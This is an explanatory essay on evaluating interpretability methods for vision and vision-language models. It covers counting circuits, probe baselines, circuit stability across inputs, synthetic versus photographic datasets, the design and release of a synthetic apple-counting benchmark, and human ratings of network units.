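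The team then patched the model's 784 attention heads one at a time. They counted a head as important if copying its output changed the gap between the two answers' scores by more than 0.05, and 43 heads qualified. This number depends heavily on the cut-off. In the published ranking of the top 20 heads, the first three score between 0.72 and 0.80, but the twentieth scores only 0.054. If the ranking uses the same score, the other 23 important heads must score between 0.050 and 0.054, and a cut-off of 0.055 would leave only 19.

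The finding about the strongest attention heads is firmer. The top three are all in layer 26, and their outputs often translate directly into the correct number. Several important heads in layers 16 to 22 attend mostly to the picture, but their outputs rarely translate into the correct number. This fits the paper's account, in which middle layers take information from the picture and later layers assemble the answer.

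The pairs can't show that the information is a count, because all the dots are the same size and the dark area grows with their number. The polygons would make a better test. If the program measures their radius from the centre to a corner, a hexagon has twice the area of a triangle of the same radius, so three hexagons cover as much of the canvas as six triangles. The team ran the patching experiments only on dots.

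### A count that is readable from the start

Che and colleagues warn that on such simple pictures a linear probe can get the count right more than 99% of the time before the language model has processed them. They use this to criticize earlier studies that used probes to explain how VLMs count.

The dot pictures show how this can happen. Every dot sits in the middle of a cell, so all the cells with dots contain identical pixels, and so do all the empty ones. Let *d* be the list of pixel values in a cell with a dot and *e* the list for an empty cell. In a picture with *N* dots, the average over the 144 cells is

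*e* + (*N*/144)(*d* − *e*).

Each extra dot moves this average the same distance along a straight line, so a linear probe can recover *N* from it. The probe can then give each possible answer *k* the score *kN* − *k*²/2, which is highest when *k* equals *N*. With three dots, the answers 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4.

A probe that predicts the count from layer 20 with 99% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has counted anything. Researchers should also train the same probe on the raw pixels, or on the vectors that enter the first layer, and report how much layer 20 improves on that baseline. If the baseline is 99%, there is almost no room for improvement and the test can't detect counting. A comparison with an untrained network, like the one Sanghavi used for depth and boundaries, would reveal the same problem.

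Another solution is to average only the vectors of patches that contain objects, as Che and colleagues did in their own probing experiment. The dots in the dot pictures all look alike, so at the input this average is the same however many dots there are, and the probe can't get the total from it. The probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, which agrees well with the patching.

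The team found a related problem in AttentionLens, a tool for interpreting attention heads that trains a separate decoder for each head to reproduce the model's final output. On the polygon pictures, these decoders matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time on average across all 784 heads, so hundreds of heads seemed to take part in counting. The team's own method, HeadLens, trains one decoder per layer on the combined output of its heads and then applies it to each head. It averaged 15.7%, and only a few heads stood out.

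### From dots to realistic pictures

Che and colleagues also tested whether training models on simple pictures helps them with realistic ones. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 pictures, half of dots and half of polygons. Besides ordinary training on the right answers, they trained selected layers to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of the heads they had identified. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

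| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic objects | 73.5% | 79.8% | 84.8% |
| PixMo-Count | 58.8% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| CountBenchQA | 80.4% | not reported | 82.1% |

The team's main result, a gain of 8.36 points on outside counting tests, is the average of the first two rows, the first of which is for generated pictures. On the two tests with real-world images, the gains were 5.4 and 1.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning alone produced 4.6 of the 8.36 points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on knowing which heads matter.

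The improvement shows that something the model learns from dots and polygons is useful for realistic pictures, so the model probably doesn't handle the two in completely separate ways. But the circuit found on dots may not be the one the original model used to count objects in photographs. The fine-tuning adjusted the attention weights in every layer, so it could have built a new procedure or only made the model better at answering with a number.

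Qwen3-VL-8B trained on pictures with up to ten objects also improved on pictures with 11 to 20 dots, from 35.0% to 48.2%. It had therefore not just memorised ten answers, but a better estimate of dark area could produce the same improvement. The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the colour or shape of a single polygon. Its average score on three general tests of visual reasoning fell by 0.3 points, whereas counting practice had raised it by 1.54. Training on simple shapes alone is therefore not enough to produce the gain, although the two training runs also differed in the number of pictures and in which weights they adjusted.

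The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the original model. Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and listed the 20 heads whose replacement reduced performance most on each task. The lists for dots and real-world counting were very similar. Counting also shared more than a third of its important heads with tasks that require reasoning, but few with naming colours. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 784 would have about half a head in common, so chance can't explain the overlap.

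Still, a head that writes out the final number would be on both counting lists even if the model arrived at the number in different ways. A stronger test would be to disable everything except the circuit found on dots and see whether the model can still count objects in photographs.

### Different inputs, different circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on language models. The study contains no images, but it addresses whether finding a different circuit means that the model works differently, a question that arises whenever researchers compare dots with photographs.

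The task was to copy a word. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The team changed only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With four levels of word frequency, one mixed set and three fresh samples of each, this gave 75 circuits.

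The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but in the largest model, a new sample of words from the same frequency level changed the circuit almost as much as a switch from rare words to common ones. The average overlap, measured by IoU, was 0.366 between circuits for different frequency levels and 0.385 between circuits for the same level.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections that appeared at only one frequency level to the core that all the circuits shared. These connections improved performance at the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as at their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most levels alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation.

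The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. The tests then showed that the circuits for the two differed in both structure and function, as expected.

In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. By analogy, a circuit found on simple images might lack connections that the same mechanism needs for more complex ones.

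The team also found that scores depend on how strictly a researcher applies a circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 points. A list of important heads, like the one for counting dots, doesn't specify connections, so two different circuits could have the same list.

Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits in vision models also vary from one search to the next. A researcher who wants to compare circuits for dots and photographs should therefore repeat the search several times on each to see how much overlap to expect, then test each circuit on the other kind of picture. Dots and photographs differ far more than rare and common words do, so a real difference in mechanism is more likely than it was in the language study.

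### Photorealistic scenes with exact labels

Researchers can render realistic-looking images and still control what is in the scene. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of 12,000 computer-generated kitchen scenes. Each scene contains the ingredients for one of ten recipes, and the model has to identify the recipe. The scenes use five kitchens and 29 ingredients, and most ingredients have several 3D models. The program varies the lighting, the camera and the textures of the floor and walls, and adds irrelevant objects such as saucepans.

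For every picture, the program outputs an exact mask of each visible ingredient and a file with everything needed to recreate the scene. A researcher could use the file to remove the rice from a kitchen and render the scene again, producing a matched pair of pictures with and without rice. The photorealistic pictures of cats and cars in the counting study have neither masks nor scene files, because an image generator doesn't work from a list of objects with known positions.

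Rendering takes about 10 seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card, so the whole set needs about 33 hours on one card. Rendering another 100 pictures to complete 100 pairs would take 17 minutes. The preparation takes more work, since Hill and colleagues had to find 3D models for all the ingredients and select the kitchens by hand.

Realistic light makes the pairs slightly less clean. Removing a bottle also removes its shadow and its reflection in the worktop, so the two pictures differ outside the bottle's mask. The same would happen in a real kitchen, but a researcher who patches only the positions under the mask would miss part of the change.

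Realistic datasets can also contain shortcuts. In PseudoKitchens, mince appears only in chilli, yoghurt only in smoothies and syrup only in chocolate fudge cake. A model can identify these recipes from one ingredient and ignore the rest.

Some pictures may not show enough to identify the recipe. A fruit salad contains only fruit, while a smoothie contains fruit, milk and yoghurt, so if the milk and yoghurt are out of view, the picture fits both recipes. An ordinary classifier built on CLIP features got only 67% of the kitchens right, compared with 80% for a set of bird photographs with 200 species. Missing ingredients may explain part of the difference. Researchers who want to use the set to study how a model combines evidence should first remove pictures whose visible ingredients fit more than one recipe.

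*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes a compromise that takes less work, which is to paste cut-out objects onto photographs of scenes. Some networks learn to name the object and others to name the scene. A good heatmap method should give the object more importance in the first group than in the second. The objects and backgrounds are real, and the position of each object is known exactly, but the combinations can be unusual, such as a dog in a bathroom.

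### Do rankings carry over to photographs?

A simplified dataset can be useful even if its scores don't match those on photographs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that a synthetic benchmark must at least put models in the same order as real data do. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d<sub>i</sub>*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s positions in the two rankings. The same measure works for interpretability methods, but only if there are enough of them. With five methods, two random rankings have a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

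The main difficulty with heatmaps and circuits is that nobody knows the correct ranking on photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) avoids this problem for another kind of method, which trains a network to represent properties such as colour, shape and size separately. The team built a robot arm to hold objects in front of three cameras, so they had exact labels for more than a million real pictures. They then rendered the same scenes in two styles, one simple and one so realistic that people could hardly tell the renders from the real pictures.

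The team trained 270 networks, using six methods with various settings. Networks trained on rendered pictures did poorly on real ones, but the renders were useful for choosing a method. The method and settings that did best on simple renders beat a random choice on real pictures 78% of the time, where 50% would mean the renders were no help. Those that did best on realistic renders beat a random choice 72% of the time, so extra realism brought no benefit.

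This is encouraging for simple images, but the experiment changed only how the scenes looked. Even the real pictures showed a single object against a plain background. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the images change from a few objects on an empty background to a crowded street.

Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, tested that larger step. They studied methods that learn to separate objects without any labels. Four well-known methods did very well on simple synthetic sets but failed on photographs. To explain this, Yang and Yang defined seven measures of how complicated a picture is. One is the concavity of an object's outline,

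1 − (area of the object) / (area of the smallest convex shape around it),

which is 0 for a ball and much higher for a chair. Others measure how much the colours vary within an object and how closely the background resembles the objects. By altering photographs to reduce these differences, they traced the failures to the varied appearance and shape of real objects and backgrounds. Anyone who builds a synthetic set can calculate the same measures to see how far it is from the photographs of interest.

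Hill and colleagues tested eight interpretable classifiers on pictures of simple coloured shapes and on photographs of animals and birds. Each classifier first predicts named concepts, such as "contains fruit", and then uses these to choose an answer. The classifiers' accuracy rankings on shapes and animals are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between shapes and birds is only 0.31. The two sets of photographs agree even less, with a correlation of 0.18. One method causes much of the disagreement, as it came first on birds, seventh on shapes and last on animals. Several of the eight are variants of one design, and accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier's explanations are right.

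In one comparison, results on shapes predicted which method would do better on the other datasets, but not by how much. Hill and colleagues used SAEs to split broad concepts into narrower ones, such as "contains fruit" into "contains apples", and compared the result with a control that had the same architecture but no labels from the SAEs. The SAE version identified the narrower concepts better on every dataset, but its lead in AUC ranged from 0.04 on birds and 0.05 on shapes to 0.13 on kitchens and 0.15 on animals.

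Heatmap methods also rank differently across sets of photographs. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods on six types of convolutional network and four datasets: ImageNet and collections of satellite images, food and scenes. They removed pixels from most to least important, measured how much the networks' accuracy fell, then repeated the test in reverse order. The methods' rankings often changed with the dataset, the network and the order of removal, but changed little between stages of a single network's training.

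There is therefore no single ranking on photographs for a synthetic set to match. If a ranking from CLEVR-XAI disagrees with one from ImageNet, the cause could be the simple pictures or the different network. To separate the two, a researcher would have to test the same network on both kinds of picture, then compare the disagreement between those rankings with the disagreement between rankings from two sets of photographs.

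Explanations of individual units depend on the choice of photographs too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Bau and colleagues' naming procedure to 123 units of a scene-classification network, once with labelled photographs from ADE20K and once with photographs from Pascal. The two collections produced very different names for 60 of the units. For example, the procedure named one unit a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

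Part of the reason may be that the two collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but in 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training images. Dots on a white canvas look unlike the training images of almost any model, but a large collection of photographs can also be a poor match.

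## Designing a dataset that others can use

Joseph and Nanda's 2024 example, two apples plus two apples makes four, is small enough to design completely. Each picture shows one to four apples on the left and one to four on the right, on a plain background. A researcher asks a VLM how many apples there are in total. CLIP doesn't answer questions, so the researcher compares the picture with seven captions, from "two apples" to "eight apples", and takes the closest match as CLIP's answer.

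### Choosing the combinations

A number from 1 to 4 on each side makes 16 combinations, with sums from 2 to 8. Even if all 16 combinations are equally common, some sums are more common than others, because four combinations add up to 5 but only one adds up to 2 and only one to 8. A model that always answers "5" therefore scores 25%.

It is better to make all the combinations equally common, accept that the sums will be uneven, and report 25% as the score to beat. Making all seven sums equally common would cut that score to 14%, but 1 + 1 would then appear four times as often as 1 + 4. A model that used only the left group could exploit this by answering "2" for one apple and "8" for four. With the best guesses for two and three apples as well, it would be right 43% of the time, compared with 25% when the combinations are equally common.

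### Total apple area as a shortcut

If every apple covers *s* pixels, a picture with *a* apples on the left and *b* on the right has *s*(*a* + *b*) apple pixels. A model can then compute *a* + *b* from the amount of red without detecting individual apples.

Keeping the total area of the apples the same in every picture replaces one shortcut with another. With a total of 4,800 pixels, each apple covers 2,400 pixels when there are two and 600 when there are eight, so a model could infer the count from the size of any one apple.

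A better fix is to draw the total area at random from the same range for every combination, then divide it unevenly among the apples. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the range might be 2,000 to 8,000 pixels. The total area then gives no information about the sum. The average apple size still gives some, because it equals the total area divided by *a* + *b*. If the total is drawn uniformly on a log scale, the best guess of the sum from average size is right about 37% of the time.

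Widening the range to 1,000 to 16,000 pixels would lower this to 31%, but the apples in the smallest groups of eight would average 125 pixels each, about half the area of a 16-by-16-pixel patch. No range removes the clue completely. The designer can keep the narrower range and publish the 37% next to the 25%.

### Adding two groups or counting every apple

A model could count the apples in the left and right groups separately and add the two numbers, or it could ignore the groups and count every apple. Both procedures give the same answer for every picture, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them.

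In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) built a synthetic dataset to address a similar problem with networks meant to recognise objects from their parts. Researchers usually train such networks only to name the object, and accurate naming doesn't show that a network inferred the parts.

For the apples, an interchange intervention could separate the two procedures. Suppose the base picture has 1 + 2 apples and the source picture has 3 + 1. The researcher copies some activations from the source run into the base run, and the new answer indicates what they held:

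| What the copied activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 3 |
| The total | 4 |
| The left count | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| The right count | 1 + 1 = 2 |

These pictures work well because all four predictions differ. Only 88 of the 240 possible pairs of base and source with different combinations have this property, so the designer should list those 88 for users.

It also matters where in the model the researcher copies the vectors. In the first layer, the vectors over the left half of the picture encode little more than its pixels. Copying all of them amounts to pasting three apples into the picture, so any model that can count would answer "5". The test becomes informative at a position that collects information from the whole picture, such as the CLS token or the end of a VLM's prompt. A model that counts all the apples at once should have only the total there, so no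 partial swap should reliably produce "5" or "2".

Researchers need both swaps because a model might also count the left group and then keep counting through the right one. Copying its left count would give "5", but the model would have no separate right count to copy. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model may store the group counts somewhere else.

### Checking the design before using it

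A designer can find some mistakes in a dataset before running any model. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) did this for a synthetic dataset they built to test FLUENT, a method that explains a picture by choosing which of several written rules the picture satisfies. The dataset has three invented classes with two rules each, and 16 concepts, each drawn as a distinct pattern. Four of the concepts appear in the pictures but do not affect the class.

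One rule for the class "Kallow" requires an Alorn or a Vornex, requires a Krad or a Zandool, and forbids four other patterns. The second rule for Kallow also requires an Alorn or a Vornex but allows neither a Krad nor a Zandool, so no picture can satisfy both rules. Each of the 16 concepts is either present or absent, which gives 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible combinations. The team checked all of them and found none that satisfied two rules. Each of the six rules fits 2,304 combinations, so together they cover about 21%, and the generator draws only pictures that fit one of the rules.

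Having two rules per class makes the test more demanding. Two versions of the ConvNeXt V2 network each classified more than 94% of the pictures correctly, but FLUENT found the right rule for 93.7% of the pictures with one version and only 54.0% with the other. FLUENT detects the concepts with separately trained classifiers, so this result shows what those classifiers could extract from each network, not how the network chose the class.

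The exhaustive check covered only the logic of the rules. Mirhaji and colleagues report that they did not control for shortcuts in the backgrounds or specify the version of the generating software. The test pictures also changed with the amount of training data. One rule for the class "Vumble" accounted for 33 of that class's 100 test pictures with 500 training pictures per class, but 62 with 5,000. A change in score between those settings could therefore come from the change in test pictures.

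An older dataset of simple shapes, dSprites, includes every combination of its properties exactly once, so no property is related to another. It has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions in each direction, which makes 737,280 images, according to software documentation from Cerebras, an AI chip company. Apple sizes and positions have too many possible values to include every combination, but the designer can use the same 500 total areas for each of the 16 combinations. This gives 8,000 pictures in which total area is exactly unrelated to the sum.

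The designer should then train a simple classifier on each recorded property, such as the apples' average size or how spread out they are, and see how well it predicts the sum. If any classifier scores well above 25%, the designer should fix the dataset or publish a warning with it. Training the same kind of classifier on the raw pixels gives a baseline for later probes.

### The files to release

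A user who receives only pictures and answers can measure accuracy but can't run most of the tests in the earlier sections. The apple set would need five kinds of file:

| File | What it contains | Why users need it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 8,000 pictures in a lossless format such as PNG | JPEG compression would alter pixels around each apple, so matched pictures would differ in the background too |
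| Masks | One full-size mask per apple | Users can convert them to any patch size with any rule |
| Scene records | Each apple's side, position and area, both group counts, and the sum | Users can train probes on the group counts and look for shortcuts nobody has tested |
| Matched pairs | The names of two pictures and a note of what differs | Users can run activation patching on the same pairs |
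| Generator | The code, the versions of all software it uses, and a seed for each scene | Users can redraw any scene or make new ones |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. With the same code, software and seed, the program makes the same choices and draws the same scene.

Several kinds of matched pair would be useful. One kind adds an apple and leaves the others unchanged. A second adds an apple but shrinks the others to keep the total area constant. A third moves an apple from left to right, turning 2 + 2 into 1 + 3, which changes both group counts but not the sum. In a fourth, only the sizes and positions change, so copying a count from one picture to the other should not change the answer.

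### Splits, baselines and trained models

Two researchers can compare scores only if they test on the same pictures, so the designer should publish fixed lists of pictures for training, tuning and testing. The tuning set is for choosing a method's settings. Arras and colleagues instead chose settings on the same CLEVR-XAI questions they used to report scores. For researchers who train their own networks, a further split could leave some combinations out of training. If the task is addition, for example, the split could leave out 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, and the network could still learn the answer "5" from 1 + 4 and 4 + 1. Testing the network on the missing sums would then show whether it had memorised the ones it was trained on.

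Related pictures have to stay in the same split. Mirhaji and colleagues also tested FLUENT on photographs of bees, and all 600 test photographs were exact copies of images in the set they used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Judging by the file names, 447 of the 600 also came from the same observation as a training photograph. The team disclosed both problems and warned that the scores don't establish how well the method works on new observations. In the apple set, the two pictures in a matched pair are nearly identical, so they should go into training or testing together.

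Joseph's *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library* documents a small "induction" dataset that Prisma generates and caches, along with a ready-made model configuration for it. If the user supplies no test set, Prisma's training code splits the data itself. This is convenient for a first experiment, but two users could end up testing on different images.

The same documentation gives baselines for small ViTs trained to name the three shapes in dSprites, where guessing would score 33%. A network with one layer reached 53.5% and one with two layers reached 99.6%. Networks with attention but no feed-forward parts needed four layers to reach 99.1%. A researcher looking for a circuit can use these figures to pick the smallest network that does the task well.

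Publishing trained networks lets people compare methods on the same weights. Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke (2025) released a classifier with the synthetic pictures in *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, where a picture's class depends on whether the circle, square or triangle is missing. They supplied a compiled version and the raw weights, which load with their laboratory's own software package. However, a ranking of methods from one network may not hold for others, since heatmap methods on FunnyBirds ranked differently on different networks. The apple set should come with networks of several designs, each trained from more than one random start.

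### Licences, formats and upkeep

ImageNet's access terms limit its photographs to non-commercial research and education. A researcher may share them with colleagues only if the colleagues first agree to the same terms. A designer can avoid redistributing the photographs by publishing only the labels and the original file names, but users then have to obtain the photographs themselves and prepare them in exactly the same way as the designer did. Computer-drawn images of apples don't have these restrictions, as long as the licences of any 3D models and textures allow the designer to publish the images.

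Old files can also become hard to load. Prisma distributes its segmented ImageNet subset as archives of images and masks, with a custom Python script to load them. Hugging Face hosts the dataset, but current versions of its loading library don't support such scripts. The archives still open, but a new user has to write a replacement script. Plain image files and a table that any program can read are likely to stay usable longer.

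In February 2025, the Prisma repository had 13 recorded changes and two "likes". The data had last changed in May 2024. Likes are a poor measure of use because people can download a dataset without liking it. Papers that report results on a dataset are better evidence of use, and their results are easier to interpret if every release has a version number and old versions stay available.

### Sharing people's judgements of units

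A dataset can also record how well people understand parts of a network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) introduced one called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. The responses are ground truth about how well people can predict a unit's behavior, not about the image, the task or the model's computation.

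In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. With natural images as examples, the networks averaged about 80%, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. But the new images were the most extreme in ImageNet, and people did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks.

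About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. The team also released the rest, marked for development and debugging. They set no fixed split because predicting scores for new networks requires a different split from studying one network. This is a fair reason not to impose a single split, but publishing one for each purpose would have made later results easier to compare.

IMI was meant to help researchers replace human participants. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a move from human experiments to computer-run ones. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without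 Humans* (2024). According to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces IMI's ranking of the networks. The three researchers reused IMI within a year, although two of them had helped to create it.

Colin and colleagues, a different team, later found a flaw in the human task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT because they could still see what the unit did not respond to and eliminate the wrong image.

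In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues measured each score from its new baseline and concluded that the ranking reverses, because the ViT gained more over its baseline. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the ViT about 26 of a possible 46, roughly 57% in both cases, so it is safer to conclude that the difference disappears. Either way, an automatic score that reproduces IMI's ranking may also reproduce the effect of elimination.

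In Colin and colleagues' test, participants identify where a feature responds, so they can't answer by eliminating a wrong image. In their pilot, a network's scores were more stable when they tested more features than when they repeated the test on the same ones. A designer who can collect only a fixed number of human responses should therefore spread them across many features.

### Fitting methods to the benchmark

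Zimmermann and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on automatic scoring with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". They present this as an opportunity, but it is also the main risk of a shared benchmark. If everyone reports results on the same pictures, researchers can compare methods, but they can also keep adjusting a method until it does well on those pictures in particular.

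Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a method, each of which would be right on 70% of all possible scenes. With 200 test pictures, chance alone moves a score by about three points in either direction. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, although it is no better than the rest. With 2,000 test pictures, it will score about 72%. Versions of one method usually make similar mistakes, which keeps the best score closer to 70%, but a whole field may try far more than 20 versions, which pushes it higher.

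Newly generated scenes are a partial remedy. After researchers have submitted their methods, the maintainers of the apple set could generate 2,000 pictures with new seeds and run every method on them. A method that had adapted to the earlier pictures would lose its advantage. The new pictures would also be absent from the training data of any VLM under test, and nobody can guarantee that for a set that has been public for years.

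New seeds don't help if a method has adapted to the generator. A heatmap method that works only on plain backgrounds would do just as well on the next 2,000 apple pictures. To detect this, the maintainers would have to change the generator itself, for example by adding shadows, other fruit or textured tables. They could also require results on a benchmark with a different structure. Klotz and colleagues mention one for SAEs that combines distinct objects into collages and tests whether each type of object has a feature that responds to it.

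Scores on each new test set also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, because a method that got 80% last year may have been tested on easier scenes. The maintainers can keep the original test set for comparison with old papers, and rerun a few standard methods on both sets to measure how much harder the new one is. Rerunning them requires working code, so the maintainers should ask for code along with scores.
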